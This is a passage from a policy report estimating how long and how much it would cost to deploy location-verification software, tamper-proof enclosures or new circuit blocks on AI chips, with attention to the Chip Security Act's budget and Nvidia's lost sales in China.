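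A very large number of chips can also remain uncovered even when the covered share is high. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold accelerators equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If that total triples in 2026, it will be about 60 million at the end of the year. Suppose every chip sold from January 2027 had a feature that nobody could add to older chips. If total computing power then grew by a factor of 2.3 each year, 92% of it would be covered after three years. The 60 million H100-equivalents sold earlier would still lack the feature, and they equal about 35 times the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

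A smuggler or a secret project would need only a small part of this. One per cent of it is 600,000 H100-equivalents, twice the size of Colossus 1, a large data centre that xAI built in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a laboratory with 1 million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at once. A limit on the very largest training runs could still work despite this remainder, but a rule meant to keep every capable cluster under supervision could not.

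### What happens if chip growth slows

The stock of AI chips may not keep growing 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI expects total spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026 and says rapid growth after that is not guaranteed. If the stock grew 3.3-fold a year from 60 million H100-equivalents, it would pass 1 billion by the middle of 2029. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* ends at 100 million, and estimates that data centres would need 62 GW of power for that many. A stock of 1 billion would need far more electricity than companies are likely to have by then, even with more efficient chips. In that forecast the stock grows by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 at each step, so 2.3 is a more sensible planning figure for dates after 2028.

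Suppose instead that yearly spending stays at its 2026 level. Companies sell about 40 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so sales would still rise to 52 million in 2027 and 68 million in 2028. A feature present on every chip from January 2027 would cover 46% of computing power after one year, 78% after three and 89% after five. If sales kept growing at the current pace, it would pass 90% in less than two years.

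The forecaster who expected tamper-proof chips to need 6–12 years used a growth factor of 1.65, credited to the AI 2027 forecast but well below the growth in that forecast's own totals. The figures would be consistent if 1.65 measures growth in production before improvements in each chip. The forecast assumes that chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, and 1.65 × 1.35 is about 2.2. Before borrowing a growth rate, it helps to check whether it includes better chips as well as more of them.

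### Three calendars from January 2027

The three calendars share these assumptions:

- The starting decision falls on 1 January 2027.
- Wide coverage means 90% of the computing power in the chips that the participating designer has sold. Nvidia's chips supply just over 60% of the world's total, so 90% of them is a little more than half the world's computing power.
- Owners cooperate, nobody defeats the feature and no old chips retire.
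- The dates count chips sold. Chips probably start running one or two quarters after sale, so coverage of running chips would come 3–6 months later.

**Software on existing chips.** Nvidia agrees to install location software on every new machine, and the government agrees to run the landmarks. Coding takes four months and testing three, so the software is ready on 1 August 2027. Owners of older chips then need six months to install it. This scenario assumes that 95% of the older computing power supports attestation, that owners install the software on 80% of that, and that 90% of the resulting share can reach a landmark. This covers 68% of the older stock, so *u* is 0.32. All newer chips count as covered, including those at sites without an internet connection, which would need audits instead.

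**Retrofitted enclosures.** A funder commits enough money for a full flexHEG project, and data-centre owners agree to let technicians in. The separate projects take 18 months, integration 6 and red-team testing 6, so the design is ready on 1 July 2029. Scher and Thiergart allow about a year for mass production and fitting. In this scenario, technicians fit enclosures to half of the older computing power in that time, so *u* is 0.5. Every machine sold after 1 July 2029 also gets an enclosure, which is possible only if factories prepare for production before the tests end.

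**A new chip design.** A designer accepts a complete specification, so nobody has to negotiate or invent anything later. With the shortest lead time for a new block, 26 months, large shipments would begin in March 2029. Older designs would still be on sale then. When Nvidia moved to Blackwell, Hopper chips supplied about 13% of its newly sold computing power in the second quarter of 2025 and 5% in the third. The calendar therefore allows three months for the changeover and starts the formula on 1 June 2029. Nobody can add the block to older chips, so *u* is 1.

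| Calendar | Feature ready | 90% covered at 3.3 | 90% covered at 2.3 | 90% covered at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | August 2027 | July 2028 | December 2028 | June 2030 |
| Enclosures | July 2029 | November 2030 | June 2031 | June 2033 |
| New chip design | March 2029 | May 2031 | March 2032 | February 2035 |

At a growth factor of 2.3, software reaches wide coverage in about two years, enclosures in four and a half, and a new design in just over five. The new design ships four months before the enclosures are ready but reaches 90% coverage nine months after them, because enclosures also protect older chips. This order could easily change. If the enclosure failed its attack tests and needed the 15 months of redesign and retesting from the earlier example, it would reach 90% coverage in September 2032, six months after the new design. If the designer had just missed a design deadline,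 all the dates for the new chip would be a year later.

The new design also leaves the most computing power uncovered. At a factor of 2.3, about 450 million H100-equivalents would lack the block when coverage reached 90%, more than seven times the whole stock at the end of 2026. About 65% of that computing power would be less than four years old.

Software for the new block need not delay the date of wide coverage. Nvidia took 9–16 months to get from the first H100 systems to usable confidential computing. At the same pace, the new block's software would be ready between December 2029 and July 2030. Chips sold before then would already contain the circuits and could receive the firmware later, so the software could be finished while new chips replace older ones. It would delay wide coverage only if owners refused the update or the firmware exposed a fault in the silicon.

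Governments could shorten the later calendars by retiring old chips early. In the enclosure calendar, fitting three-quarters of the older computing power instead of half would bring forward the 90% date at a factor of 2.3 by about ten months, to August 2030. Paying owners to scrap the same quarter would have almost the same effect but would also remove working capacity.

### Mistakes in adding lead times

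The most common error is to count deployment twice. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 2–5 years for new chips already includes fleet turnover, while Ansari adds 4 years of deployment to the research period. A reader who added three years of turnover to the 2–5 years would get 5–8 years, nearly the same as Ansari's total of 5.5–8. The match would come from counting turnover twice, so it would not be independent confirmation.

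The formula can show whether a deployment period is reasonable. Reaching 90% coverage in four years corresponds to a growth factor of only about 1.8 a year. At 2.3, four years would bring coverage to 96%, so Ansari's extra period is right only for slow growth or a strict coverage standard. Petrie and Aarne's displacement time of 2.7–3.9 years matches coverage of about 90% to 96% at a factor of 2.3. At 3.3, the same shares would take 1.9–2.7 years, and their total for built-in flexHEG would fall from 3.7–7.9 years to 2.9–6.7. Their estimate therefore depends on the growth rate, which has since changed and could change again.

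It is also easy to start the count too early. If Congress required a new circuit in January 2027 but officials defined it only in a final rule a year later, the designer's 26 months would begin in January 2028. Large shipments would then start in March 2030 instead of March 2029, even if every engineering estimate were correct. Restarting an old estimate from today gives a date that is too late if a company has already done part of the work. For example, Nvidia already has location software, so the four months of coding in the first calendar are probably too long.

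Finally, some estimates give the date of first shipment as the date of coverage. Nvidia announced full production of the H100 in September 2022, but Hopper chips did not supply half of the computing power in its fleet until 2024. In the new-chip calendar at a factor of 2.3, design and production take 26 months, and reaching 90% coverage takes another three years after large shipments begin.

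## Estimating engineering and running costs

Published cost estimates range from under $1 million for a software location scheme to $100 million for a large outside flexHEG project. They cover different parts of the work, so a planner choosing between software, an enclosure and a new chip has to separate those parts before comparing costs.

### The cost per chip

A feature's cost has four parts: one-off development, hardware added to each chip, computing power the owner loses, and yearly operation. For a single chip:

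cost per chip = *D* ÷ *N* + *H* + *s* × *V* + *Y* × *t*

- *D* is the development cost, and *N* is the number of chips that carry the feature.
- *H* is the cost of extra parts or silicon in each chip.
- *s* is the share of the chip's output that the owner loses through slower work or downtime, and *V* is the chip's price.
- *Y* is the yearly operating cost per chip, and *t* is the number of years the chip stays in use.

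| Part | Who pays first |
|---|---|
| Development | The chip designer for firmware and new silicon, or a government or donor for an outside project |
| Added hardware | The designer or server builder, who may add it to the price |
| Lost performance and downtime | The chip's owner |
| Operation | BIS, the designer or a contractor, plus the data centre's own staff |

Sales lost to buyers who distrust the feature are a separate cost.

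If a designer spends $100 million on a feature and sells 2 million chips that contain it, development costs $50 per chip. If the feature also slows a $30,000 chip by 1%, the owner loses computing power worth $300, six times as much. A slowdown of only 0.17% would cost owners as much as development. At a 1% slowdown, development would be the larger cost only if the designer sold fewer than about 333,000 chips.

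The $30,000 price is realistic. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the price at tens of thousands of dollars per chip. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* values 1,700 H100-class chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. AI Frontiers mentions a smuggling deal for more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million, which is at most $37,500 each and probably includes the smugglers' markup. At these prices, a 1% loss costs between $250 and $375 per chip. For *N*, an estimator can use the unit numbers in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, which include 5th and 95th percentiles.

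### Developing software

IAPS estimated that a software-only, delay-based location scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer later gave the same figure as the cost of rolling out a firmware update, which is a narrower task, so the figure is best cited with IAPS's original scope.

A rough budget shows that IAPS's figure is possible. Renting 50 landmark servers at $100 a month each would cost $240,000 over four years. The remaining $760,000 would pay for about three person-years of programming and maintenance at $250,000 a year. But 500 landmarks, the upper estimate of how many are needed for good accuracy worldwide, would cost $2.4 million to rent over the same period. A support desk with one person on duty around the clock would need about five employees, costing $1.25 million a year. IAPS's estimate therefore fits a small service that data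 centres mostly run for themselves.

Even a large overrun would add little to the price of a chip. Nvidia says its location tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, CBS News reported. Spread over that many chips, a $1 million cost is at most $10 each, and a tenfold overrun would raise that to at most $100.

Critics expect much higher costs. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk*, a May 2025 opinion article in Tech Policy Press, argued that useful tracking would need "vast infrastructure", reliable international cooperation and intensive verification. The number of servers involved does not support the claim about infrastructure. The claims about cooperation and verification are more persuasive, because officials still have to find out why a chip failed its check, often in another country.

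### Developing enclosures and new silicon

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 52 to 92 person-years for flexHEG comes to $13 million to $23 million at $250,000 per person-year. This is near the bottom of their $10 million to $100 million range for an outside project, but it excludes integration, attack testing and equipment. Equipment could easily be the largest item. The example reliability trial, with 3,000 enclosures, would need 3,000 accelerators, which would cost $90 million at $30,000 each. Customers could do paid work on those accelerators during the trial, so the project might not have to buy them. A funder should settle this before approving a budget.

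The cost of a new circuit block is harder to estimate, because chip designers do not publish what one block costs them and foundries keep mask prices confidential. *AI Chips* (2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studies production costs using a hypothetical 5-nanometre GPU, with 90.7 billion transistors in the same area that held 15 billion in an older Nvidia chip. According to eeNews Europe's *5nm wafer costs double says AI chip report*, wafer costs roughly double at that process. A wafer is the silicon disc on which a foundry prints many chips at once, so its price belongs in *H*. That price does not include the cost of designing a security block, and Nvidia has since moved to newer processes.

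Without published figures, a planner can build a budget from assumptions:

- 240 person-years of design and verification at $250,000 each: $60 million
- a small test chip and outside specialists to attack it: $10 million
- one extra set of masks for the full accelerator: $30 million

The total is $100 million, the same as in the first illustration. It should include the cost of the masks only if the feature forces the company to manufacture a corrected version of the chip. If the architects accept the block early enough, it shares masks the company would have bought anyway, and the total falls to $70 million.

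Petrie's embedded off-switches would need a new mask for each batch of chips if each batch had its own key. If one mask costs $500,000 and changes with every 10,000 chips, the keys add $50 per chip, as much as all the development costs in the first illustration. With a new key for every 100,000 chips, they add only $5, but a stolen signing key would then work on ten times as many chips.

### Added hardware

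Petrie's 10,000 off-switch blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. If a wafer costs $20,000 and yields 50 working chips of that size, each chip uses $400 of silicon, and the blocks account for about $2 of it.

Estimating the cost of a governance feature by its chip area leaves out what else the designer could have put in that space. An H100 is close to the largest chip that a foundry's equipment can print in one piece, so the designer cannot make it bigger to fit the feature. If the feature displaces 0.5% of the computing circuits, the owner of a $30,000 chip loses performance worth $150. An estimate by area should therefore state whether the chip has room to spare.

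The closest published figure for enclosures is the price of the flexHEG proof of concept, under $5,000 per unit. Most of that was for the AI processor, so the remaining parts cost less than $2,500. A production model could cost more because it would need stronger protection and a guarantee processor fast enough for data-centre networks, but large orders would lower the price. A guarantee processor that draws 50 W would use only about $140 of electricity in four years, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

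Location checks that use existing features need no new hardware. In its article *The Chip Security Act*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, calls checks run within existing confidential computing a "low-cost deterrent", because a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to falsify the location of thousands of chips. It accepts that tamper-proof mechanisms in the silicon would probably need significant further research. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the cost, power use and performance effect of location features depend on how precise the location must be. A rule that requires only the country is therefore likely to cost less than one that requires the building.

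### Lost performance, downtime and false alarms

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip loses 3% of its computing power to encrypting NVLink traffic and 11% to encrypting memory traffic, which is worth $900 and $3,300 on a $30,000 chip. Dedicated encryption circuits would lower these costs but would require a new chip. Nvidia dropped link encryption from its eight-GPU confidential computing mode, evidently to avoid the loss of computing power.

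Counting only the chip's price also understates the loss. An owner who needs 1% more chips to do the same work also needs 1% more servers, network equipment and electricity. Suppose the other equipment costs $15,000 per chip, and each chip accounts for 1 kW of power, including cooling. Four years of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour then costs $2,800, and the total, including the $30,000 chip, is $47,800. A 1% slowdown costs $478 per chip, about 60% more than 1% of the chip's price.

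Downtime reduces output just as a slowdown does, and a 1% loss over four years equals about 15 days without the chip. A $30,000 chip that lasts four years loses about $20.50 of its value a day, so a faulty licence check that stopped 100,000 chips for one day would cost their owner about $2 million. One such outage in four years would add only about $20.50 to the cost of each chip. That average leaves out most of the harm, which would fall on whoever needed the data centre that day.

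False alarms cost more if they destroy hardware. If each enclosure ruins its accelerator when triggered, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a year would destroy 0.4% of accelerators in four years, an expected loss of $120 per chip. Enclosures that only delete their keys would avoid most of this loss, because a technician could load new keys after an inspection.

### What the Congressional Budget Office counted

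The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that the committee's version of the Chip Security Act would cost BIS $12 million over 2026–2031. The estimate covers ten extra employees at an average of $240,000 each per year, or $2.4 million a year for five years. CBO put $1 million of the spending in fiscal year 2026, $2 million in each of the next four years and $3 million in 2031. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. Fiscal year 2026 ended in September without the bill becoming law, so the spending would start later than CBO assumed.

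CBO also expected BIS to deny more licences and a few more people to face penalties for breaking export law, but it estimated the effect on federal revenue and on automatic spending at less than $500,000 each over ten years.

The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act requires CBO to report whether a bill would impose requirements on private firms that cost more than a yearly threshold ($214 million in 2026). Exporters of advanced AI chips already need a licence, and BIS does not presume it will approve one. CBO therefore treats a new security requirement as a change to the terms of a permission the government could already refuse, and does not count its cost as a mandate.

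This exclusion could leave out most of the cost. If companies exported 2 million chips a year and a required feature cost $300 per chip, the total would be $600 million, nearly three times the threshold, and CBO would still not count it. The Standard's report that the bill could create new compliance costs for Nvidia is therefore compatible with CBO's estimate.

The one duty on companies that CBO did count would require firms that make, sell or transfer advanced chips without needing a licence to give the Commerce Department information on request. CBO expected firms to have this information readily available and concluded that the cost would stay below the threshold of $214 million a year. The true cost could be a tiny fraction of that limit. The $214 million is therefore not the price of the Chip Security Act, and a cost below the threshold is not evidence that the security features are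 cheap.

The $12 million also excludes inspectors. At CBO's salary figure, the 45 inspectors needed to visit 500 foreign sites twice a year would cost $10.8 million a year, excluding travel, which is more than four times the yearly cost of the ten employees. Five inspectors for the riskiest sites would cost $1.2 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027 and say that even this would not fully close the agency's resource gap.

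They therefore prefer checks that companies can perform alongside BIS. Exporters could carry out the checks as a condition of their licences, or BIS could accredit independent auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet. Either arrangement would move much of the cost from the federal budget to exporters and their customers. If BIS imposed the checks as licence conditions, CBO's method would leave out that cost as well.

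### Pings compared with inspections

In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen concluded in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* that location verification could work at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They judged each method by its accuracy and security, and by whether officials could verify the result and repeat the check. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks, which CSET calls "pings", met all four criteria. Inspections by post or video, and inventory software, fell short on security.

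In an interview for Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Feldgoise described a comparison of pings and inspections that simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would find. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

Infobae described pings as the cheapest of the bill's options, but CSET's cost comparison covered only pings and inspections. It did not review sworn company statements, which would almost certainly cost less than either but are weaker evidence. CSET compared cost per diverted chip found, so a method could have the lowest total cost and still do badly by this measure.

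As an invented example, suppose smugglers have diverted 10,000 of a million exported chips. Pings cost $2 million a year and flag 20% of the diverted chips, or $1,000 per chip found. The 45 inspectors cost $10.8 million and find 60%, or $1,800 per chip. Even if the inspectors found every diverted chip, they would cost $1,080 per chip, still more than the pings. But at the assumed 60% rate they would find three times as many chips as the pings, which could matter more to a government trying to stop a secret project.

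If smugglers learned to evade the pings and the share flagged fell to 10%, each chip found would cost $2,000, and the inspectors would be the better value. CSET's result therefore depends on the evasion rates its model allows. Using many scenarios makes the result less sensitive to any single input, but an error in the model's structure would affect all of them.

CSET also found that pings scale better than inspections as companies deploy more chips. If the number of sites doubled to 1,000, the inspection programme would need 90 inspectors and $21.6 million a year, while the same landmarks could serve the new sites. A separate cost analysis, summarised in CSET's *Export Controls*, recommended pings supplemented by a small number of inspections. In the example above, pings and five inspectors would cost $3.2 million a year, or $3.20 per chip.

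The error rate could change that figure far more than the price of servers could. An hour of staff time costs about $136 at CBO's salary figure, so spending an hour on each of the 10,000 daily false alarms in the earlier example would cost nearly $500 million a year. Acting only after failures on three days in a row would reduce that to about $50,000 a year. Errors that recur because of odd network routes would add to that cost, so testing before the checks begin is worth the money.

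CSET recommends that each responsible company start with its preferred method, and that BIS choose a standard after a testing period, so several companies would pay for similar software. If ten of them spent $1 million each, the $10 million total would come to only $10 per chip over a million chips. For the later system, CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The government would have to decide whether that organisation charged exporters or received public money.

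### Which part dominates

The table applies the formula to three features, assuming a $30,000 chip and four years of use. The published inputs are IAPS's upper limit for software, the top of Petrie and Aarne's $10–100 million range for the enclosure, the cost of the prototype's parts and the 3% loss from encrypting NVLink traffic. The number of chips, the 1% loss for the licence checker and the licensing service's cost of $5 million a year are also assumptions. The enclosure column includes two inspections a year.

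| Cost per chip | Location software, 1 million chips | Built-in licence checker, 2 million chips | Enclosure and guarantee processor, 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | $1 | $50 | $200 |
| Added hardware | None | $2 | $2,500 |
| Lost performance | Close to none | $300 | $900 |
| Chips destroyed by false alarms | None | None | $120 |
| Operation over four years | $13 | $10 | $43 |
| Total | $14 | $362 | $3,763 |
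| Share of chip's price | 0.05% | 1.2% | 12.5% |

The largest cost is operation for the software, lost performance for the licence checker and added hardware for the enclosure. Published estimates focus mostly on development, but it is the largest cost only when few chips carry the feature. If a treaty required enclosures on only 20,000 accelerators, $100 million of development would come to $5,000 each, more than all the other costs combined.

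For a widely used feature, extra engineering can be a good investment. If another $100 million of work on the enclosure's encryption cut the performance loss from 3% to 1%, it would cost $200 per chip over 500,000 chips and save owners $600 per chip. The developer would pay for the work while the owners received the savings, so a developer concerned only with its own budget might not do it. A government that funds the project or sets the standard could require a limit on the performance loss before the design is final.

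## Market-access and trust costs left out of engineering estimates

The $362-per-chip estimate for a built-in licence checker leaves out the sales a designer loses if buyers think another government could watch or disable the chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that chip companies worry less about the technical cost of such features than about their effect in markets that want neutral suppliers. These lost sales are hard to estimate because governments restrict chips for several reasons at once and rarely say which mattered most. Nvidia's experience in China is the best-documented case.

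### Nvidia in China, 2025–2026

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, the reduced-capability chip it had made for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. In the next quarter, H20 sales fell by $4 billion, according to The Standard's *AI giant Nvidia beats earnings expectations but shares fall*.

In July, weeks after the Trump administration reversed the restriction, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by US experts that the chips could track users or be disabled remotely. Nvidia strongly denied this, and the CAIS Action Fund quotes its public position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

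No US law required such features at the time. The Chip Security Act was a bill about two months old, and the public did not learn of Nvidia's optional location software until December. A proposal in another country's legislature was therefore enough to raise the suspicion.

According to Fortune (2025), the press reported in August that Chinese officials were pushing local companies, especially those with government ties, to stop buying Nvidia chips. The United States granted licences for some H20 sales that month, but Nvidia earned only about $60 million under them.

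The H200 followed a similar course. After President Trump approved sales to China in December 2025, BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: sales to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and chips entering the United States for that test faced a 25% tariff. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department official told Congress Nvidia had sold none by 24 February.

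In its August 2026 quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026) said that the Chinese government had restricted H200 purchases and that it had been unable to sell all the chips its licences allowed. It had taken another charge, of $0.4 billion, and could not pass the tariff on to customers. Sales of all licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them to China and gave no reason.

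### How much governance features can explain

| Episode | What held sales back | Could suspicion of governance features explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| H20, April to July 2025 | US licence requirement | No, because the requirement came before the regulator's summons |
| H20, August 2025 to January 2026 | Chinese pressure on buyers, limited US licences and a planned 15% payment to the US government | Partly |
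| H200, January to October 2026 | Chinese import limits, and the US tariff, testing and volume cap | Partly, but probably less |
| H200, from November 2026 | Nvidia's own decision | There is little evidence for it |

The second episode offers the best chance of setting an upper limit on the trust cost. H20 sales must have been at least $4 billion in the quarter to April 2025, since they fell by that much in the next one. If the August licences had let sales return to $4 billion a quarter, Nvidia would have taken in about $8 billion in H20 revenue in the two quarters to January 2026, or $7.9 billion more than it did. Chinese reluctance to buy cannot account for much more than that, and probably accounts for far less, because the licences covered only certain products and customers. If suspicion of hidden features accounted for between a tenth and a half of the $7.9 billion, it cost Nvidia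 $0.8 billion to $4 billion in revenue over six months. These fractions are guesses, because no Chinese document separates the effect of suspicion from other causes.

China's treatment of the H200 suggests that support for domestic chips mattered more than fear of spying. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to a Reuters report relayed by Financial Express. A government convinced that the chips contained an American off-switch would probably not allow that. But it might accept the risk in commercial data centres and refuse it in government ones, and the pressure in 2025 did fall mainly on companies with state ties.

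China also had a reason to restrict Nvidia regardless of what its chips contained. Baptista and Pan wrote in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (October 2026) that the Chinese government promoted domestic alternatives and required companies to seek approval before importing Nvidia chips. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 a year later. CSIS expects China to present even a limited tracking requirement as American overreach. If the security complaint is mainly a justification for a policy China would follow anyway, removing the feature would not bring back many sales.

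In November 2026, the Trump administration announced tighter export rules the day before Nvidia decided to stop selling to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*. Nvidia made the decision during the 11 days between Jensen Huang's resignation and his return as chief executive, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). The interim management was under investigation by Congress and had good reasons to stop the sales that were unrelated to the design of Nvidia's chips.

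### Practically zero or 34%

In December 2026, Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to practically zero. Two months earlier, Baptista and Pan had reported an estimate by the market research company IDC that Nvidia held 34% of China's data-centre AI chip market in the first half of the year, with 678,000 chips.

- **Period.** IDC's estimate ends in June. Huang spoke after Nvidia had stopped its licensed shipments.
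- **Unit.** IDC's shares count chips. A share of revenue or computing power would differ if Nvidia's chips were dearer or faster than the others.
- **Products.** IDC did not say which Nvidia chips it counted. Huang may have meant only the advanced ones that need a licence.
- **Smuggling.** IDC also did not say whether it counted chips that reached China illegally. Nvidia would not include those in its own sales there.

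IDC's half-year count probably includes many cheaper cards that need no licence. Nvidia's accounts show that licensed Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion in the quarter to July 2026, or less than $0.9 billion. At $25,000 each, that is fewer than 36,000 chips, about 5% of IDC's count. Smuggling probably does not explain the rest. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, or 70,000 per half-year, so smuggling would have had to grow about ninefold to account for the rest.

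Nvidia's total revenue from Chinese customers is a poor substitute for either figure. Customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, accounted for $7.9 billion, or 8%, of its revenue in the same quarter. That total includes products other than AI accelerators, and chips that Chinese companies bought for data centres abroad. Huang could therefore be right about licensed accelerators even though Chinese customers brought in billions of dollars.

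Neither share measures the effect of governance features. Multiplying the fall from 95% to 34% by the size of the market would also count losses caused by the export bans, the tariff and Huawei's growth.

### What the published losses measure

The figures in press reports measure different things. Huang's $50 billion is the size of the whole Chinese AI market, which he called "effectively closed" to US companies in 2025. Nvidia would not have won all of it, and a chip feature was not the reason it lost its sales there. The $4.5 billion charge for the H20 is a write-down of inventory and purchase commitments, so it is smaller than the revenue Nvidia could have earned by selling the chips.

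Financial Express reports that around 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. At $25,000 each they would be worth $15 billion, but Nvidia's disclosed sales of licensed Hopper chips in the two quarters to October come to at most $3.3 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sold, or the count is too high. An estimator should not add the $15 billion to Nvidia's losses until somebody explains the gap.

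The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules on overseas data centres could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the rules would not affect total revenue because the company had a backlog of orders. Nvidia may lose that much in sales to the affected customers without losing total revenue, since it can sell the same chips to other customers while demand exceeds supply.

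Selling unwanted stock in other countries works much less well for a chip made for one market. By late August 2025, Nvidia had sold some H20 stock outside China, for a benefit of $180 million according to Fortune (2025), which is 4% of the $4.5 billion charge. A feature that makes a general-purpose chip unwelcome in one country therefore costs less than one that leaves a company with a special version it cannot sell.

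### The security objection and the reply

Some opponents argue that foreign buyers would be right to distrust the features. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that hackers could find or disable chips, and that older chips could keep a security flaw long after the rules had changed. It predicts that these risks, together with slower chips and privacy concerns, would push some countries towards Chinese suppliers.

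The main precedent for these costs is the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. The chip attached a data field to each call that let the government recover the key and listen. In 1994, a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the chip, and only one commercial phone used it. According to CSIS, European and Asian companies sold rival products by advertising their independence from the US government.

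Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the Clipper chip's data field so that the chip encrypted their calls but the government could not read them. The flaw let owners escape the control but did not expose them to eavesdroppers, contrary to the center's description of it as letting unauthorised people in through the backdoor. Clipper is therefore better evidence that buyers avoid products with built-in government access, and that owners can defeat such controls, than that hackers will exploit them.

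The CAIS Action Fund replies that, unlike Clipper, location checks need no new hardware, do not read the owner's data, and would have publicly known workings. The software would use Nvidia's existing attestation channels. The companies would hold the location data and report to the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Nvidia has argued that software under the user's control is not a hardware backdoor.

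The group also says the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes establishes only that the bill does not *require* one, so a company could still install one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law adds that the Senate version would require officials to study ways to modify the function of illegally acquired chips. A foreign buyer might reasonably wonder how a later Congress would use the results.

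The reply is convincing for owner-installed software that only reports a location, but much weaker for offline licensing or embedded off-switches. Foreign owners already depend on Nvidia to sign their chips' firmware, but these features would give a government a regular, visible way to use that dependence.

There is less evidence from other countries. CSIS compares the chips to the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because its software gives the US control over it. Rising costs and a wish for independence also played a part, so the effect of US control is hard to separate from the other causes, as it is with the H20. Neither CSIS nor the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law estimates how much the features would reduce chip sales.

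### Entering the cost as a range

An estimator can treat the loss as an expected value:

expected cost = yearly profit at risk × added probability of exclusion × years of exclusion

The yearly profit at risk from losing a market is the yearly revenue that market would bring if it stayed open, multiplied by the gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) and by the share of those sales the company could not replace elsewhere. Nvidia's gross margin was 75% in the quarter to July 2026.

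The added probability is the chance of exclusion with the feature minus the chance without it, so it leaves out exclusion that would happen anyway. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that Nvidia assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China in its latest quarterly outlook. If the chance of exclusion there is already 90%, a new feature can add at most 10 percentage points. The larger risk is now in markets that are still open.

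The example below uses a group of such countries that buys $10 billion of accelerators a year. All inputs except the margin are assumptions, and the last row spreads the cost over 2 million chips.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales the company cannot replace | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Yearly profit at risk | $1.5 billion | $3.75 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Added probability of exclusion | 1 point | 5 points | 20 points |
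| Years of exclusion | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Expected cost | $15 million | $375 million | $6 billion |
| Cost per chip | $7.50 | $188 | $3,000 |

The middle case adds about 50% to the $362 for a built-in licence checker, and the high case adds more than eight times as much. The inputs are unlikely to all be at their worst together, so $6 billion is closer to a ceiling than a forecast, but the range is still far too wide to leave out. CSIS puts the yearly cost of running 100 to 500 landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million, while one added percentage point of probability in this market would cost the company $75 million a year if it could not replace the sales.

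More engineering research would barely narrow the range. It would be more useful to ask buyers, such as cloud companies and procurement officials in several countries, which features would make them choose another supplier. The answers should differ by feature. According to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, earlier proposals for kill switches and geofencing met strong industry resistance, partly because of the likely effect on international sales. Estimates should therefore give an off-switch a higher probability of lost sales than an optional location check. The probability might be lower for a design that gave buyers' governments a share of the signing keys, as flexHEG could, than for a switch under US control alone.

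The years of exclusion should extend beyond the life of the feature, because a buyer who has moved to Huawei's chips has rewritten software and trained staff, and will not return immediately when a designer removes a licence check. Two to four years, or roughly one or two generations of chips, is a reasonable planning range for a customer who has switched completely.

The estimator also has to decide whose loss to count. Nvidia loses money on every sale China refuses, but a US government that wants to keep advanced chips out of China might count the same refusal as a benefit. Huang argues that the absence of American chips strengthens Chinese rivals and weakens US influence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that China will build its own industry either way and that American chips would help it in the meantime. Huawei's growth fits both arguments, because US controls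 and Chinese import limits reduced Nvidia's supply at the same time.

### Sales that verification could make possible

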